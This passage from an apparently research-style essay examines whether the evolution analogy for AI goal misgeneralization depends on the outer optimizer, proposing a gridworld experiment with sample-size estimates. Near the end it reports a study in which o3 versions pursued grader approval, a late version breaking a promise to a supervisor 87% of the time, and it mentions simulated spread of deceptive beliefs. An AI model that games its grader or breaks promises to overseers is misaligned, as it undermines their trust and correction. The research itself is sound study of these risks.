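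Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think the optimizer matters, but they do not find this reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that natural selection had to fit everything it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA. It therefore favoured simple solutions, and genuinely caring about friends is a simple way to look like a good friend. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need for such a simple solution. This is compatible with *AGI Ruin*, since both optimizers could produce proxies, but different ones.

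Two replies question the description of human evolution itself. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that evolution has no constant target, because a change in climate can make a useful trait harmful. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence greatly increased the number of humans, which is a success by evolution's own measure.

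### What a swap can and cannot test

| View | Prediction if only the outer optimizer changes | A further change that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any outer loop tends to produce proxies (*AGI Ruin*) | Proxies with every optimizer | Remove the inner loop; proxies should remain |
| A small genome favours simple values (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Possibly a different proxy | Reduce the number of meta-parameters |
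| Nesting causes the mismatch (Pope) | Little difference | Remove the inner loop; the mismatch should shrink |
| Targeted updates remove bad behaviour (*Selective breeding*) | Fewer proxies with a meta-gradient | Add a few training cases where the proxy fails |
| Dense feedback leaves fewer solutions (*The Standard Analogy*) | Little difference | Score more of the learner's behaviour |

A matched swap cannot test Sotala's point, because it keeps the score fixed for every optimizer. It also cannot settle whether human population growth counts as success, which is a disagreement about what to measure, or show how much of their motivation people learn in their lifetimes. Steven Byrnes, answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, but mentions a rival school, including Steven Pinker, that gives lifetime learning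 a smaller role. If that school is right, human evolution was less nested than Pope's reply assumes.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have made this swap and tested the resulting goals. Krueger and colleagues came close with their two outer loops, but neither loop backpropagated through the inner learning. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) puts an evolution strategy around a network that changes its own connections during its lifetime. It models the nesting well but has only one outer optimizer. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates populations of AI models that inherit beliefs, some of them deceptive. It found that deceptive beliefs spread unless the evaluators improved and the tests also adapted, but it varied only the selection pressure, not the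 search method.

### Tasks where a goal and a proxy separate

Any experiment that tests the evolution argument needs a task where two goals earn the same score in training but lead to different choices afterwards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built several such tasks for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent stays competent in a new environment but scores badly because it pursues the wrong goal.

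Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough.

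These agents learned by an ordinary policy-gradient method with no inner loop, so a learner can acquire a proxy without nesting. This result doesn't contradict Pope's reply, because he claims only that human evolution is poor evidence about how often AI systems acquire proxies. But it does mean that an experiment needs a group without an inner loop, to measure how much nesting adds.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent would hit it by accident.

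They also found that one agent's critic and policy had learned different proxies. The critic predicted the most reward at positions next to the end wall, but when the experimenters made that wall permeable, the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 trials. Examining an agent's learned values therefore can't replace observing its behavior.

### How a wide perturbation could change the goal

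A reward function with three numbers shows how the optimizer could matter even when two goals earn the same score. Suppose an agent learns in a room where a coin always lies in the top-right corner. Its learned reward for reaching the corner is a single number, $w$. Its reward for touching the coin is a product, $uv$, because the signal from the coin passes through two weights in a small network. In training the agent gets both at the same moment, for a total of $uv+w$. Suppose also that it learns best when the total is 1, so that the outer score is

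$$F=-\tfrac12\,(uv+w-1)^2 .$$

A pure coin-seeker ($u=v=1$, $w=0$) and a pure corner-seeker ($u=v=0$, $w=1$) both have the best possible score of zero. If the search starts close to zero, with $u=v=0.1$ and $w=0$, a meta-gradient with small steps reaches the proxy without mutation, ending with a reward of about 0.94 for the corner and 0.06 for the coin. The corner's single weight grows faster because the gradients for $u$ and $v$ are each multiplied by the other weight, which is small.

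If the search starts at the pure coin-seeker instead, the meta-gradient is zero and nothing changes. An evolution strategy optimises the blurred score, which for this $F$ is exactly

$$\tilde F_\sigma=-\tfrac12\Big[(uv+w-1)^2+\sigma^2(1+u^2+v^2)+\sigma^4\Big].$$

The term with $u^2+v^2$ penalises the coin-seeker, which relies on more weights that a perturbation can disturb. With $\sigma=0.1$, its blurred score is about −0.015, against −0.005 for the corner-seeker. The evolution strategy would gradually move the reward from the coin to the corner, although the outer score was never higher for the corner. With $\sigma=0.001$, the initial pull would be 10,000 times weaker. In a genetic algorithm with mutations of 0.1, a coin-seeker's offspring would lose about three times as much score on average as a corner-seeker's. Selection would probably favour corner-seekers there too, to a degree that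 depends on the selection rule.

Given this example, the runs should start from widely scattered reward functions, with the same set of starting points for every optimizer. Otherwise all the runs might find the corner early, and the experiment would miss optimizers that abandon a goal they already have. Half of the runs should also use a reversed network, in which the coin's signal passes through one weight and the corner's through two. If the preference reverses as well, the optimizer favours whichever goal is simpler to encode and has no special tendency to produce proxies. That would support Yudkowsky and Soares's emphasis on simplicity.

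### The design

The inner learner could be an agent in a 5 × 5 room. Its policy has about 100 weights and gets 200 policy-gradient updates per lifetime, so a full meta-gradient has to store only about 20,000 weights. The room is small enough to calculate expected rewards exactly, which removes sampling noise and accounts for the effect of earlier weights on later data. The outer loop sets the roughly ten numbers of a reward network, including the discount factor, and its score is the number of coins the agent collects.

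| Factor | Settings |
| --- | --- |
| Outer optimizer | Meta-gradient; evolution strategy with $\sigma=0.001$; evolution strategy with $\sigma=0.1$; genetic algorithm with mutations of 0.1 |
| Horizon | All 200 updates; windows of 5 updates |
| Inheritance | Each lifetime starts from new random weights; each lifetime starts from the previous learner's weights |
| Inner loop | Present, in every combination of the above; absent, with each optimizer setting the policy weights directly |

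The four optimizers, two horizons and two inheritance rules make 16 groups, or arms, and direct training adds four more. Everything else stays fixed. With ten meta-parameters and 250 mirrored pairs, an evolution strategy's estimate has a correlation of about 0.98 with the gradient of its smoothed score. Any difference between the two evolution strategies should therefore come from the smoothing radius rather than noise.

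In the arms with inheritance, every candidate in the next lifetime starts with the weights of the learner trained on the current reward function, which in a genetic algorithm is the best one in the population. Successive lifetimes then resemble windows of one long lifetime, and the outer loop ignores effects that carry over from one to the next. Inheritance could therefore cause some of the same short-sightedness as truncation, and crossing the two factors would show how much their effects overlap. A genetic algorithm could also let each offspring keep its own parent's weights. This version should be a separate experiment, because selection would then act on learned behaviour as well as on reward functions, as in population based training.

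In half of the runs in each arm, the coin should be in the corner of every training room. In the other half, it should be somewhere else in 2% of the rooms. When the coin is always in the corner, the score doesn't favor seeking the coin over seeking the corner, so the result depends on starting points, drift and smoothing. The runs with exceptions test whether a meta-gradient makes better use of a little evidence against the proxy, as the selective-breeding essay predicts.

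A second proxy would help test whether different optimizers produce different proxies. For instance, the corner could have a coloured floor in training, and the colour could move elsewhere in the tests. In a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to favour colour over shape.

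### Measuring the goal

The main test puts the coin and the corner at equal distances in opposite directions and records where the agent goes. An agent that reaches neither may be lost. To tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable its path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a policy without one. In their small grid world, this comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

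The experiment should run this test in two ways. In the first, a learner spends its lifetime in an ordinary room and is then tested in the changed room without further learning. In the second, a new learner spends its whole lifetime in the changed room with the same reward function. Pope's description of human evolution matches the second version. A learner rewarded only for reaching the corner would fail both tests, but one rewarded for the coin might fail only the first, if it had picked up a habit of walking to the corner.

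The experimenter can also read the learned reward for the coin, the corner and the colour, as well as the discount factor. Comparing these values with the agent's choices would show whether a proxy is in the reward function or only in the trained policy. The directly trained arms have no learned reward, so choices are the only measure that covers all 20 arms.

All these comparisons should use runs at the same training score, for example when each first reaches 95% of the best possible score. Runs that never reach it should be reported separately, since leaving them out could hide an optimizer's failures. Each run should then continue for a fixed number of outer updates and be tested again, because drift and smoothing keep changing the reward function after the score stops improving. The spread between runs also matters, because two optimizers could produce the same average reward for the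 coin even if one gives every learner a mixture of goals and the other produces some learners that seek only the coin and others that seek only the corner.

### How many runs it would take

The unit to count is a complete run of the outer loop, not a member of a population. If a fraction $p_1$ of runs pursues the proxy with one optimizer and $p_2$ with another, and $\bar p$ is the average of the two, the number of runs needed in each arm is

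$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% against 40%, the calculation is

$$n=\frac{(1.96\times0.707+0.84\times0.693)^2}{0.2^2}=\frac{3.87}{0.04}\approx97 .$$

| Share of runs pursuing the proxy | Runs per arm |
| --- | --- |
| 80% and 20% | 10 |
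| 70% and 30% | 24 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 |
| 55% and 45% | about 390 |

Many published comparisons of outer optimizers used three runs per method. The most extreme result possible is that every run with one optimizer pursues the proxy and no run with the other does. If the optimizers were equivalent and three of the six runs pursued the proxy, even this result would occur by chance 10% of the time. Such experiments could compare scores, but they were far too small to compare how often a goal emerges.

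Comparing all four optimizers with each other requires six comparisons, and keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% raises the number of runs needed per arm from 97 to about 150. Testing whether an optimizer's effect changes by 20 percentage points between a short and a long horizon takes about 200 runs in each of the four arms involved. If each arm is split in half by network layout or by the share of exceptional rooms, comparisons within one half need twice as many runs per arm.

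Running each of the 20 arms 97 times takes 1,940 runs. If a run has 1,000 outer updates, each with 500 lifetimes of 200 inner updates, the whole experiment takes at most about $2\times10^{11}$ inner updates. If each inner update takes 100,000 arithmetic operations, a processor sustaining $10^{11}$ operations per second would finish in about two days, so researchers can easily do more than 97 runs per arm.

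### What the results would mean

| Result at equal training scores | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| Similar proxy rates with every optimizer, higher with an inner loop than without | Nesting matters more than the search method, as Pope argues |
| Similar proxy rates with every optimizer, with or without an inner loop | The tendency is general, as *AGI Ruin* argues |
| The wide evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm differ from the other two | Large perturbations change the goal |
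| Only the genetic algorithm differs | Selection within a population changes the goal |
| Only the meta-gradient avoids the proxy, in runs with 2% exceptions | Backpropagation makes better use of rare evidence |
| Short windows change the goal with every optimizer | Truncation matters, and earlier comparisons may have mistaken it for an effect of the optimizer |
| Equal averages, but a wider spread with evolutionary methods | The score leaves the goal open, and random movement helps to decide it |

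Several of these patterns could appear together. An observed difference of zero would not rule out a moderate effect, because with 97 runs per arm and proxy rates near 50%, the margin of error on a difference is about 14 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 runs per arm.

The result in the second row would show that replacing evolution with gradient descent does not remove the problem in rooms where a proxy is available. It would not prove that advanced AI will pursue proxies, because the experimenter chose those rooms. If only evolutionary outer loops produced learners that pursue proxies, that would seriously weaken the analogy, because the same learner, with the same score and horizon, would then have different goals under the two kinds of search.

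### Testing goals by changing beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models pursue the approval of their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers in training. A model that pursues this approval behaves the same as one that aims to help its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed and observed whether they followed the grader or the developers.

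They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the developers prefer its opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it}-\text{rate of } f \text{ when the developers prefer it}.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The reversal cancels any general liking for $f$. The experiment also needs to name two parties. When Højmark and colleagues described the wishes of only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

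They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

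This is direct evidence that gradient training without an outer loop can make a model more responsive to its score. It also shows where the human analogy may fail. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not pursue it deliberately, but a language model can learn that a grader exists and reason about what the grader rewards. The proxies in large models may therefore include the scoring process itself, which the room with the coin does not represent.

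To validate the test, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party. The test usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks. They offer several explanations, including that this model's training was the least effective and that the original model already leaned towards the grader. They studied only gradient-trained models, so the results cannot show whether evolution would have produced the same change.

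The small learner in the proposed experiment has no beliefs to change, because its policy maps perceptions directly to actions. An agent that plans with a model of its world would allow an equivalent test. One copy's model could predict that the left door leads to the coin and the right door to the corner, while the other copy's model predicts the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies choose the left door would measure their preference for the coin, regardless of any preference for left or right.

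### Whether a toy result would carry over

One could object that an agent in a 25-square room has little in common with a large language model. It has a few possible goals, all chosen by the experimenter, and it cannot reflect on them. Defenders of the evolution argument could add that they care about abstract drives such as curiosity, which lead to entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. *AGI Ruin* gives little weight to any case in which the outer loop did not produce general intelligence. Pope could also object that 200 inner updates per outer step is far fewer than a billion.

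The objection limits what a null result could show, because an effect might appear only in larger learners or longer lifetimes. It matters less for a positive result, since anyone who argues that the choice of optimizer cannot affect the goal would have to explain a case in which it did. Human evolution cannot settle the question either, because it happened only once and nobody can rerun it with gradient descent.

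Researchers could also repeat the experiment with ten and a hundred times as many policy weights, and with lifetimes of 2,000 and 20,000 updates, to see whether the differences between optimizers grow or shrink with scale. For large models, they could apply the belief test of Højmark and colleagues to the language models that Hoy and colleagues trained to similar accuracy with GRPO and an evolution strategy. That comparison would have no inner loop and so could not test nesting, but it would show whether the optimizer affects a goal in a model with billions of weights.
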